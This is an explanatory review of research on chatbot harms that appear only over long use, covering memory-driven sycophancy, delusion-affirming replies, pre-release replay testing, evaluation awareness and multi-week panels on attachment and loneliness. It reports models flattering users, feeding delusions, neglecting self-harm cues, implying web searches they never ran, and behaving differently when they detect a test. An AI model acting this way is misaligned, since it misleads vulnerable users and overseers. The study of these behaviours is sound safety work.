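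These shifts are modest, and someone who talks mainly about statistics homework might never see them. But they follow a different pattern from the flattery, which did not depend on how well the model understood the student's personality. A company that tests only for flattery could therefore miss a model that gradually starts telling people what their political side already believes. Detecting the shifts required the students' own ratings, because an outside grader does not know what each student thinks.

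The experiment has three limits. GPT 4.1 Mini wrote all the histories, so the other four models continued conversations they might have conducted differently. The researchers could not test the memory features of commercial chatbots, which are not available through the programming interface (API). They also replayed only complete histories, so the results do not show when the flattery first appeared. A panel could show this by repeating the replay test after every wave.

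### What a memory system leaves out

Oddly, a short profile affected three of the models much more than the full conversation it came from. This may be partly because the models received the profile with instructions to use the person's traits in the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the history itself, but their experiment changed both at once.

Bensal and colleagues at the company Writer tested the effects of extracted memories and prompt wording separately. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality, then had models answer a related question later. On moral questions, replacing the chat history with extracted memories multiplied the rate of sycophancy by about 1.55 on average, and changing the wording of the prompt multiplied it by about 1.31.

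The measure is stricter than a count of agreeable answers because it includes only questions that the model answers correctly without any context. It is the share of those questions on which the model switches to the user's wrong answer. For GPT-5.2 on moral questions, the share was 5.7 percent with the full chat history, but 18.1 percent, 34.3 percent and 41.2 percent with the commercial memory systems Zep, MemOS and Mem0. On science and medicine the increase was much smaller, from 1.1 percent to at most 3.7 percent, perhaps because a factual question gives the model more to go on than a moral dilemma with two options.

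The main cause seems to be what the extraction step discards. Suppose Dana says that people who don't call are selfish, and Harbour replies that there could be many reasons. A system that stores only Dana's statement loses the objection. Bensal and colleagues compared conversations in which the assistant supported the user's mistake with ones in which it pushed back. Pushing back reduced later sycophancy from 24.8 to 15.7 percent with Zep, but only from 43.7 to 42.1 percent with Mem0. When the user admitted the mistake, however, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9 percent. Mem0 evidently kept what the user said but little of the assistant's replies.

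The company can at least fix a memory system without retraining the model. Storing the assistant's side of the conversation, or summarising the whole exchange, substantially reduced the problem. Memory can also improve the model's answers. When the user's stored belief was correct and the model had been wrong, the model switched to the right answer on 72 to 87 percent of the moral questions.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested the effect of profiles on a wider range of models. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing, each tailored to an invented person with a profile. Putting the matching profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase appeared in all 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile had little effect,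 so merely including a profile does not explain the increase.

The average is much smaller than the 45 points for Gemini in the student experiment, but the two numbers are not directly comparable because the Meta test counts agreement only when the claim deserved a challenge, and its profiles describe invented people. The profile's placement also matters. When 32,000 tokens of technical conversation separated the profile from the message, agreement was only 2.42 points above the level without personalisation. To predict how Harbour will treat Dana, an engineer therefore has to insert her profile in the same place and with the same instructions as the real product does.

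### When the history is delusional

Nicholls and colleagues ran a harder test than students asking about recipes. They used one conversation of 116 turns to examine what happens when the accumulated context is delusional. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation, and GPT-5.0 Instant wrote the chatbot's replies. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and Lee believed he could edit reality.

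The researchers gave this history to five other models as if it were their own, then sent a new message from Lee, such as one saying he wants to stop his psychiatric medication or one saying he plans to cut off his family. Each model received twelve such messages with no history, again with the first 50 turns, and again with all 116. Raters who did not know which model had written an answer scored it from 0 to 3 on risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion, and on safe behaviour, such as pointing to outside help.

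The history made some models riskier and others safer. GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with part of it and 2.12 with all of it. When asked about consciousness, it first denied having any and later called itself "an emergent mind". Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier. Grok 4.1 Fast was already risky with no history, scoring 1.65. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became safer as the delusion developed, and sometimes took responsibility for the earlier replies before steering Lee towards help.

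A one-message test would therefore have underestimated the danger of GPT-4o and the caution of Claude. This is some of the best evidence that long context needs its own tests, although it comes from a single history and mostly one answer per question. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), a follow-up, criticises the study for covering only five models, using a loosely controlled script and leaving out delusions about AI itself. The last criticism seems a bit unfair, given that Anima claims to be conscious.

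The length of real chat histories has a similar effect. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 excerpts from the chat logs of 18 of the 19 people in the earlier study of delusional spirals. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. After the researchers allowed for the model copying bad replies from earlier in the chat, each additional 100 messages was still associated with about 4 points more delusional behaviour.

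Their replay of GPT-4o is a reason for caution about the method. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, of which 86.2 percent showed delusional behaviour, but when the researchers reran it on the same excerpts, the figure fell to 50.3 percent. Some drop was inevitable, because they had picked excerpts in which the original replies were bad. The rerun also lacked the product's standing instructions and memory, and may have used a different version of the model. For the same reason, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the API with the apps that people use, and notes that testers almost never use the apps.

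### Testing the next model on old conversations

A company that stores conversation histories can use them to test a model before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Software grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rates serve as forecasts for the released model. After release, the same software grades real conversations so the company can see how accurate the forecasts were.

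When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between versions, OpenAI's method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases. Testing with difficult prompts that had caused trouble in the past got 7 right. But for GPT-5.4, the method's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The worst forecast was of how often a model would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test set-up and the live product, which engineers can reduce.

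A harder problem is that the old model helped write the history. By week nine, Dana's messages respond to eight weeks of replies from the old Harbour. If the new Harbour had pressed her to make the phone call in week two, she might have made it and stopped asking about her sister. Replaying week nine therefore shows how the new model treats someone the old model has already encouraged, but not whether the new model would have encouraged her too. Moore and colleagues acknowledge the same limit, since a model under test might never have reached that point in the conversation.

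The replay test's forecast could be far off. Suppose 40 of the 200 panel members end up discussing a grievance every night with the old Harbour and, when given those 40 histories, the new one feeds the grievance in 20. The test then predicts 20 cases. But if the new model's earlier replies would have kept all but ten members from reaching that stage, there could be at most ten cases. If it is more charming and 80 members end up in these nightly discussions, there could be far more than 20.

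The replay is most accurate on the day of an update, when existing users bring their old histories to a new model, and becomes less accurate each week as the new model shapes the conversation. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they were forecasting average rates across ChatGPT rather than predicting what happens to one person over nine weeks. They also point out that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a sample of one million.

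Outsiders also struggle to get histories at all. Williams and colleagues repeated their test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's private data, a surprisingly good result for old data. However, Jain and colleagues note that WildChat has only about 2.5 turns of conversation per user, so it cannot replace histories that cover months of use. A panel's stored histories, shared with the members' consent, would fill that gap.

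### Simulated users

Unlike a stored history, a simulated user can respond to what the new model says. In Spiral-Bench, a test described in the forum post *AI Induced Psychosis*, the language model Kimi K2 plays a curious and overeager "seeker" who eventually starts ranting about delusional beliefs. If the chatbot under test responds sensibly early on, the conversation can go differently.

Simulation also allows comparisons that nobody could make with real people. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses pairs of conversations in which the same distress grows, but only one conversation includes a delusion. Every model failed to respond safely less than 6 percent of the time when there was no delusion, but adding one split the models into a safer and a less safe group. Some smaller open models still detected the distress about as well when a delusion was present, but largely stopped intervening. This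 gives developers a specific failure to fix without exposing a vulnerable person to it.

The weak part of a simulated conversation is the user's half. Nicholls and colleagues doubt that a language model can reproduce a person in crisis or stay coherent over a long, gradual decline. Most of the earlier studies they reviewed stopped after 8 to 20 turns. When Bensal and colleagues asked people to rate their generated conversations, most raters found 90 percent of the science conversations at least partly realistic, close to the 94 percent for real ones. But only 38 percent of the science conversations received a rating of very realistic from at least one of four raters, compared with 96 percent of the real ones.

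Simulated users can also look realistic without behaving realistically. A simulated Dana can type like Dana but give in to flattery much sooner or much later than she would. Engineers could check for this by starting a simulation from a panel member's first two weeks and comparing the next ten simulated weeks with what the member actually did. If the simulated users became dependent at about the same rate as real ones, the company could use them to test later versions with more confidence. Mitchell and colleagues' objection that simulations miss risks absent from their training data would still apply.

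### Models that recognise tests

Models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and may behave differently when they do. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from tests. It labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5 percent of real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions. It also labeled only about 5 percent of replayed ChatGPT conversations as tests, which is a strong argument for using real histories.

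A model that can identify a test when asked may not act on that knowledge. But in one set of tests for scheming, GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to being evaluated in 26.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.018 percent in real use. Preparing real chat histories for a test can also introduce clues that it is a test. Moore and colleagues replaced people's names with invented full names, some with professional titles, which look out of place in a late-night chat. A panel member's own messages don't contain such clues, although a standard test question that appears in two hundred members' chats might still reveal the test.

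## What have panels lasting weeks found that single sessions missed?

The most direct comparison of one session with many comes from an experiment on chatbots that act like friends. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single session and answered a follow-up questionnaire about a month later. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

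### One conversation or twenty

The researchers wanted to make a chatbot more or less friendly without changing much else, so they trained a steering vector for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is another list that engineers add to them. The researchers trained the vector on about 16,000 pairs of answers, one warm and one impersonal, until adding it pushed the model towards the warm kind. When they added the whole vector, the chatbot joked, described feelings and experiences of its own, and showed an interest in the user. When they subtracted it, the chatbot became formal and distant. They also made two half-strength versions and kept the unmodified model, which gave them five variants.

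A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler than steering, but users can persuade a chatbot to abandon its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models with a prompted personality shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

Steering the model to be warmer had the side effect of making it more sycophantic. On a sycophancy benchmark, it scored 36.9 percent at the coldest setting the team tried and 88.6 percent at the warmest. Both settings were somewhat stronger than any in the trial, but the friendlier chatbots in the trial were probably also more flattering, so the results can't show whether people responded to the friendliness or the flattery.

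After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the two friendly variants, which the paper calls relationship-seeking, 11 points more engaging than the two cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as people slowly tired of the friendly chatbots and warmed to the cold ones. They rated the two kinds about equally helpful throughout. A company that chooses its next model by asking people which answer they prefer is in effect measuring the first session, so it would see the 11-point gap but not how it shrinks. OpenAI's live trial of the flattering GPT-4o update had much the same weakness.

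Attachment, by contrast, increased. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with the friendly chatbots than with the cold ones. It also rose by almost 2 points a week across all the variants, and slightly faster with the friendlier ones. Over the same weeks, people felt less and less understood by the chatbot. Addiction researchers distinguish "liking" something from "wanting" it, and here wanting increased as liking declined.

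However, distress rose mainly in the fourth week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it is a reaction to the end of the study. That reaction matters because companies do withdraw products or features, as Replika did with erotic roleplay. But researchers who measure attachment only as they take the chatbot away will have trouble distinguishing a bond that grew over a month from ordinary regret that the study is ending. To learn how attached Dana is in week nine, Harbour's organisers should ask her that week, well before they remind her that the study ends in week twelve.

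### What changed only after repeated use

Two other effects appeared after four weeks but not after a single session. People who had used the friendly chatbots for a month were more inclined to seek companionship from AI, and they leaned more towards believing that AI systems are conscious, although most still thought they are not. Emotional conversations also increased the wish for AI companionship, compared with debates about government policy. The table gives the differences in points out of 100, with an asterisk marking those that were not statistically significant.

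| Outcome and comparison | After four weeks | After one session |
|---|---|---|
| Wish for AI companionship, friendly v cold chatbot | +5.8 | +1.3* |
| Wish for AI companionship, emotional v political topics | +7.5 | +2.7* |
| Belief that AI is conscious, friendly v cold chatbot | +4.9 | +0.9* |

The researchers randomly assigned people to a variant within each study, but they did not randomly assign them to one session or twenty. Both groups came from the same recruitment pool, which makes them more comparable, but people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may still differ from people who sign up for a single conversation.

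The timing of the questions is another problem. The four-week group answered them on the last day, minutes after talking to the chatbot, while the single-session group answered them about a month after their only conversation. One conversation might therefore have shifted people's beliefs for a few days, with the effect gone by the follow-up. It is also unclear whether the effects in the four-week group would have lasted another month. The table does show fairly well that one short conversation has no detectable effect on these attitudes a month later.

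A different measure avoids the timing problem because both groups took it straight after a conversation. At the end, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and could either say goodbye to their chatbot or finish at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. In the four-week group, 44 percent did so, compared with about 28 percent of the single-session group. The second figure is implied by the reported odds ratio of 2.02, which Kirk and colleagues describe as "twice as likely" even though it compares odds rather than probabilities. The chatbot's friendliness influenced the decision only in the four-week group. The effect was uneven, as many people also said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, and some of them felt worse afterwards.

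Differences in who signed up are unlikely to explain all of these findings, because the goodbyes, the growing distress and the wish for companionship are consistent with one another.

### Number needed to harm

Kirk and colleagues estimated how each participant's liking for the chatbot and separation distress (sadness about stopping) changed over time. In 23.0 percent of participants, liking fell while distress rose, which the researchers interpret as a sign of dependency. Both rose in 45.2 percent and both fell in 18.1 percent. In the other 13.8 percent, liking rose but distress did not.

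They then expressed the effect of the friendly chatbots as a number needed to harm, a figure that doctors use for the side effects of drugs. It is the number of people who must receive a treatment for one more of them to suffer the harm than would have done otherwise:

*number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with the treatment − risk without it)*

There was one extra case of the pattern for every 23 people who had a friendly chatbot rather than a cold one. That is a difference in risk of about 4.3 percentage points, which with the paper's odds ratio works out at roughly 25 percent of people with friendly chatbots against 21 percent with cold ones. If Harbour's maker gave a friendly version to a thousand people and a cold version to another thousand, it should expect about 43 more cases in the friendly group. There was one extra case for every 11 people who had both a friendly chatbot and emotional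 conversations, compared with people who had neither.

"Harm" is a strong word here. It means that one set of ratings drifted down while another drifted up, whereas in a drug trial it might mean a stroke. The main classification uses only the direction of each trend, so a tiny drift counts as much as a large one, and the jump in distress in the final week will have tipped some people into the dependency group. The statistical evidence for the figure of 23 is also fairly weak, and weaker than the evidence for 11. Kirk and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, and a two-sided test would have put the result right on the usual threshold for significance.

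The trial recorded no emergencies. Participants could press a button to report harm during every conversation, but they used it only for technical faults. If the mild pattern appeared in one extra person out of 23 across a product with hundreds of millions of users, it would affect millions of people, but nobody has yet shown that people with the pattern later neglect their sleep, work or friends.

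### Loneliness and well-being

Friendly chatbots did not make people healthier or less lonely over the month, and the friendly and cold groups ended with similar scores on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact. Friendly chatbots improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than cold ones, but this advantage shrank over repeated conversations.

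People who discussed their emotions for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy. But they were no worse off than the single-session group, while the policy debaters were slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotional conversations more likely failed to help than caused harm. The comparison with the single-session group is again not randomised, and the paper reports an estimate of 0.09 with an interval of 0.08 to 0.25, so one of those numbers is probably a misprint.

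A smaller American trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, with surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21. Replika had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. But people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their interactions with friends and family, and people who wanted company at the start were more likely to see it that way.

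The scale behind that link measures how large an effect people perceived, whether good or bad. Someone who thought Replika had greatly helped their marriage would score the same as someone who thought it had greatly damaged it, so the link isn't evidence of harm. The study also can't show whether the link takes weeks to form, because participants first answered these questions on day 7.

Texting with a person may reduce loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. Fortune (2026) describes a trial in which first-year students texted every day with either a chatbot built to be an ideal friend or a randomly chosen fellow student. Only the students with a human partner became less lonely. According to a newsletter summary by Lila Metko, the trial lasted 14 days and both groups had less negative mood than a control group. The human pairs had met in person at the start, which may explain some of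 their advantage.

### The revised MIT trial

The conclusions of the best-known trial in this area have changed. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages for *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. This was the randomised half of MIT and OpenAI's work on emotional use of ChatGPT. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

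The first version, from March 2025, attributed various effects to the assigned conditions. OpenAI's summary, for example, reported that non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy use. The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects from any condition. It still reports that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

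The earlier claims were fragile because they concerned effects that appeared "especially with heavy use." The researchers randomly assigned who would have non-personal conversations, but participants chose how long to talk. An effect that shows up mainly among heavy users therefore depends on comparing self-selected groups, and random assignment does not protect that comparison.

The association with heavy use has the same problem, since lonely people may use ChatGPT for longer. In a news story on the MIT Media Lab's site, Fang warned against concluding that more use necessarily causes harm, and noted that the trial had no group without a chatbot. It took weeks to observe how much people would choose to use the chatbot, but that does not mean the outcomes took weeks to get worse, because some participants may have been doing badly from the start.

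Longer studies can have this problem too. According to 404 Media, the laboratory that ran the student trial also surveyed more than 2,000 people every quarter for a year, and again found that people who reported more chatbot use were lonelier. Four waves may show whether chatbot use or loneliness came first, but they can't rule out that something else caused both.

### Taking ChatGPT away

One way round the problem is to make some existing chatbot users stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Both groups had to abstain, which made it harder for participants to guess what answers the researchers hoped for.

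More than four in five participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2 percent of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected. Although participants were not looking for a companion, those in the fourteen-day group became less lonely than those in the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The fourteen-day group also saw more people in person and felt better supported, but did not spend significantly more or less time working.

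The daily questionnaires make this the clearest case of an effect that grew over time. Over the two weeks, the gap between the two groups widened in both reported social contact and time spent socialising. A test lasting a day or two would have caught only the start of that divergence. Some participants explained that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would normally have typed into ChatGPT, though this appeared explicitly in only 7.7 percent of the written answers, and 42.3 percent described little or no change.

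Two weeks after the block ended, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely than the one-day group, and it also reported feeling more competent and more in control of life. The last two differences had not been significant at the end of the block, so a study that stopped then would have missed them. The follow-up reached only 442 of the 625 people, which somewhat weakens its findings. The fourteen-day group also said it was still using AI much less than the one-day group, but the usage records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference, so a questionnaire about use is a poor replacement for a log.

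The loneliness result is less secure than the result for social contact. The effect is small, and participants knew whether they had spent two weeks without AI. They had also agreed to abstain for $40 a week, so anyone who felt unable to manage without ChatGPT would not have signed up. However, the effect was larger in people who had held an account for longer, while daily minutes of use made no difference. This would fit with ChatGPT gradually replacing small requests to other people over months, but it could also mean that early adopters differ from later ones.

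These findings conflict less than they seem to with the British trial, which found no effect. Kirk and colleagues compared a friendly chatbot with a cold one, so if having an assistant reduces contact with other people, it would have done so equally in both groups and the comparison would have missed it. Guingrich and Graziano included a group without a chatbot, but ten minutes a day with an unfamiliar app is a small change to someone's life. With about 90 people in each group, they could also reliably detect only differences of around 0.4 standard deviations or more, unless the repeated measurements made the study considerably more sensitive. The effect Zhao and colleagues found on loneliness was a quarter of that size.

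This suggests adding a break to the Harbour panel, with Dana and half of the other members not using Harbour for a fortnight in week ten. If they then started seeing their friends again, the organisers would have much better evidence that Harbour was affecting their social lives than they could get from watching Dana's use rise while her social life shrank.

### Effects that showed up early

Some effects of long use can be detected without a long study. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues gave 1,364 Americans either no chatbot or one that agreed with them, stayed neutral or argued back. Participants with a chatbot discussed a personal problem with it every other day for three weeks.

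People normally prefer to take personal problems to friends and family. That preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the group with the agreeable chatbot than in the neutral group. The difference emerged early and then persisted, although the abstract's wording, that people "became" nearly as likely to consult the chatbot over three weeks, sounds like a gradual drift. The later sessions were not needed to find the effect, but they showed that it did not wear off.

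The same team had already found warning signs in a separate, single-session experiment. In it, 592 people talked to either an agreeable or a neutral chatbot about a problem, then imagined raising it with someone close to them. Those who had used the agreeable chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and felt less need to discuss the problem further, than those who had used the neutral one. The effects were small, but a company could measure them in an afternoon.

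However, in a single session researchers can only ask people what they expect. By the end of the three weeks, participants had spent time with friends and relatives and could report on it. Those with the agreeable chatbot were a little less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues had registered this measure in advance as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

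Participants did feel increasingly understood by the chatbot from session to session, and the increase was steeper with the agreeable chatbot. The researchers wiped the chatbot's memory after every conversation, so accumulated context can't explain this. The change must have come from the users, and a replay test would have missed it.

Oddly, people in the British trial felt less understood as the weeks passed. Perhaps open agreement stays appealing longer than friendliness does, or perhaps people get bored sooner when they have to talk every weekday. The questions also differed, since Kirk and colleagues combined feeling understood with feeling connected. Until a trial varies these things separately, a panel's organisers should not assume that the feeling will rise or fall.

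*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a shorter study from Google DeepMind, had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations for some people, a profile based on a questionnaire for others, and no personal information for the rest. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, changed measurably over the five days. These changes depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation, though personalisation did affect how people sought advice and how much they disclosed.

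Kirk and colleagues had also found that memory made little difference to most outcomes, even though participants clearly noticed it. This is compatible with the replay tests in which memory profiles made models more sycophantic, because a model's answers can change a good deal without changing how its users feel, at least over a few weeks.

DeepMind's most practical discovery came from a two-day pilot with 119 people, run before the main study mainly to check that the software worked. When the team read the conversations, they found that the model was escalating the emotional content in some of them. They rewrote its instructions for every group and ran further internal pilots to check the fix. Such a pilot costs far less than a twelve-week panel, and it seems sensible to run one first.

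Because of the fix, the main study also can't show how five days with the original model would have affected people. Making the fix was surely right for the participants. But if a panel studied a product already on sale, its members would encounter the fault anyway, as would other users.

### Research chatbots and ordinary products

The six main studies differ in how closely they resemble ordinary use.

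| Study | System | What participants did | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Steered research model | Short weekday chats on emotional or political topics | Less friendly variants; one session |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Research chatbots without memory | Personal advice every other day | Neutral or challenging chatbot; no chatbot |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Research chatbots, some with memory | Daily relationship advice | Chatbot without personal information |
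| Fang and colleagues | ChatGPT in an assigned mode | Chats of an assigned type | Other modes and types |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika | At least ten minutes a day | Word games |
| Zhao and colleagues | Participants' own AI assistants | Stopped using them for two weeks | Stopping for one day |

The first three used research configurations that are not on sale. This let the researchers control the chatbot's behaviour and so get a good idea of what caused the differences between groups, but it leaves some doubt about whether a commercial chatbot would have the same effects. Kirk and colleagues tried to relate their trial to commercial chatbots by scoring 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for friendliness. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a steering strength of about 0.3, and attachment in the trial peaked at 0.5, so the products on sale were not far from the variant that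 people became most attached to.

Fang et al. and Guingrich & Graziano used real products but told participants how to use them. Only Zhao et al. started from habits people had formed on their own, and they studied those habits by interrupting them. The Harbour panel would follow months of free use, which none of the six studies did.

The amount of use matters as much as the number of weeks. The British trial lasted a week longer than Allan Brooks's delusion, but a typical participant had twenty conversations of five to ten minutes, which add up to at most three hours and twenty minutes over the whole month. Brooks spent about 300 hours with ChatGPT in 21 days, an average of about 14 hours a day.

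## How do dropout, selection and being observed distort a panel?

The Harbour panel would start with two hundred members, but its last wave would almost certainly reach fewer, and the missing members might be the ones who came to harm. Survey researchers call this loss attrition. Deng, Hillygus and colleagues (2013) report in *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* that the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, an American household survey that began in 1968, had lost nearly half of its original members by 1989, some of them through death. An American election panel that interviewed people monthly in 2008 and 2009 lost 36 percent of them in less than a year.

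### Two studies that lasted a year

At least one panel of chatbot users has lost people even faster. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform where chatbots play friends, partners and fictional characters. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey. People who had used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so, and were more likely to use them for company and confide in them. Sustained use was associated with lower well-being. Heavy users also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of that association.

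The effect is tiny, however. People whose initial use was one standard deviation above average later had well-being about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower, through their continued use. The study also measured time with other people only in the second wave, so the figures for chatbot use, time with others and well-being that support the displacement argument all come from one questionnaire. They can't show whether people turned to chatbots before or after they stopped seeing their friends.

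The researchers deliberately followed people who had stopped using the product. Of the 439 who returned, 108 no longer used chatbots, and the main analysis counted their use as zero. Among the other 331, the number who described their chatbots as some kind of companion rose from 173 to 217. That increase leaves out the people who lost interest, so a survey of only current users would exaggerate how relationships with chatbots usually develop.

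In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed a broader group of adults from Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. This appears to be the survey that 404 Media called quarterly, although the waves were four months apart. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 26 to 30 percent of participants in each wave used chatbots for advice on life decisions, conversation or company. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated in the next wave.

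The second half of that loop depends on how loneliness was measured. It appeared with a single question about emotional isolation, but chatbot use did not predict a decline on a broader, more stable measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Many participants also missed surveys. Of the 2,149 people who answered at least one, 979 completed all four and another 466 completed three.

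### How much the missing people could change

Suppose that 10 percent of the people who returned to the Character.AI study had suffered some particular harm. That would be about 44 of the 439. Nobody knows what happened to the other 743. If none of them suffered the harm, the rate among all 1,182 starters was 44 in 1,182, or 3.7 percent. If all of them did, it was 787 in 1,182, or 66.6 percent. In general:

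*lowest possible rate = share who returned × rate among returners*

*highest possible rate = lowest possible rate + share who went missing*

The table applies the same invented 10 percent to four studies. For Folk and Dunn, it counts only people who completed every wave, which slightly understates the usable sample because people who missed one wave still supplied useful data.

| Study | Length | Started | Finished | Possible rate among all starters |
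|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 2,028 | 1,820 | 9.0% to 19.2% |
| Hwang and colleagues | 4 weekly sessions | 110 | 84 | 7.6% to 31.3% |
| Folk and Dunn | 12 months | 2,149 | 979 | 4.6% to 59.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | about 12 months | 1,182 | 439 | 3.7% to 66.6% |

*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared people's own AI companions with a chatbot built for the study.

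These ranges are extreme, and it is implausible that all 743 missing people came to harm. If harm was twice as common among them as among the returners, the overall rate would be about 16 percent. But a company that wanted to reassure a regulator could quote the 10 percent without mentioning the missing people, and nobody could refute it from the data alone.

The month-long British trial kept participants much better, with just under 90 percent of those who enrolled reaching the final session. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour, with bonuses for completed weeks, and let participants miss one session a week. They also found similar dropout rates for the friendly and cold chatbots, the groups the trial was meant to compare. That is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the groups remained comparable. People who find the friendly chatbot creepy might leave that group, while people who want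 company leave the cold one. The remaining groups would then differ even if they were the same size.

Losing even a few members can also hide a small effect. Suppose Harbour's organisers switch off memory for a hundred members, half the panel, and then lose ten people from each half. They find the harm in 18 of the 90 remaining members with memory and 9 of the 90 without, a difference of ten percentage points. Depending on how many of the twenty missing people were harmed, and in which half, the true difference could be anything from 19 points to minus 1.

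### Reasons for leaving

The damage from dropout depends on why people leave. If Dana stops answering because her phone broke, her absence has nothing to do with Harbour. Statisticians would call her data missing completely at random, and losing a few such members only makes the panel smaller.

Students might leave in June because their exams are over. The organisers already know which participants are students, so the students who stay can stand in for those who left. Statisticians call this "missing at random", a confusing name because the dropout does follow a pattern. It means that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who leave are no different from those who stay.

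Attrition is dangerous when it is related to the outcome. Dana might stop answering in week eight because she is embarrassed about how often she talks to Harbour, or because she has become too unwell to fill in questionnaires. Her earlier answers may look just like those of a member who stayed and was fine. Deng and colleagues stress that researchers cannot tell from the panel's own data whether this kind of attrition has occurred, because the answers that would show it are missing.

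Dropout is slightly easier to study in an AI panel than in a household survey. A household survey collects nothing about a member between interviews, but Harbour's organisers would have Dana's conversations up to the day she withdrew. If members agree at the start that recording can continue when they skip a questionnaire, the organisers might find that someone who missed the week-eight questionnaire had just had a run of conversations at three in the morning.

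Most of the people lost from the Character.AI study had stopped using Prolific, the website for paid research tasks through which Zhang and colleagues had recruited them. A year later, 59.5 percent of the original participants were no longer active on the site. About 92 percent of the roughly 478 people the researchers could still reach answered. The researchers had followed Prolific's anonymity rules and collected no identifying details, so they had no other way to find people who had left. A panel that collected email addresses, with consent, might have kept many more participants, but with less privacy.

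People who drop out for mundane reasons can still leave a skewed sample. The odds of returning were about 37 percent lower for each standard deviation of more intensive chatbot use at the start, so the study disproportionately lost the intensive users who were most important to study. Happier people were also less likely to return. Comparing the average well-being of everyone who started with that of the people who returned a year later could therefore have shown a decline even if nobody's well-being had changed.

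### Weighting

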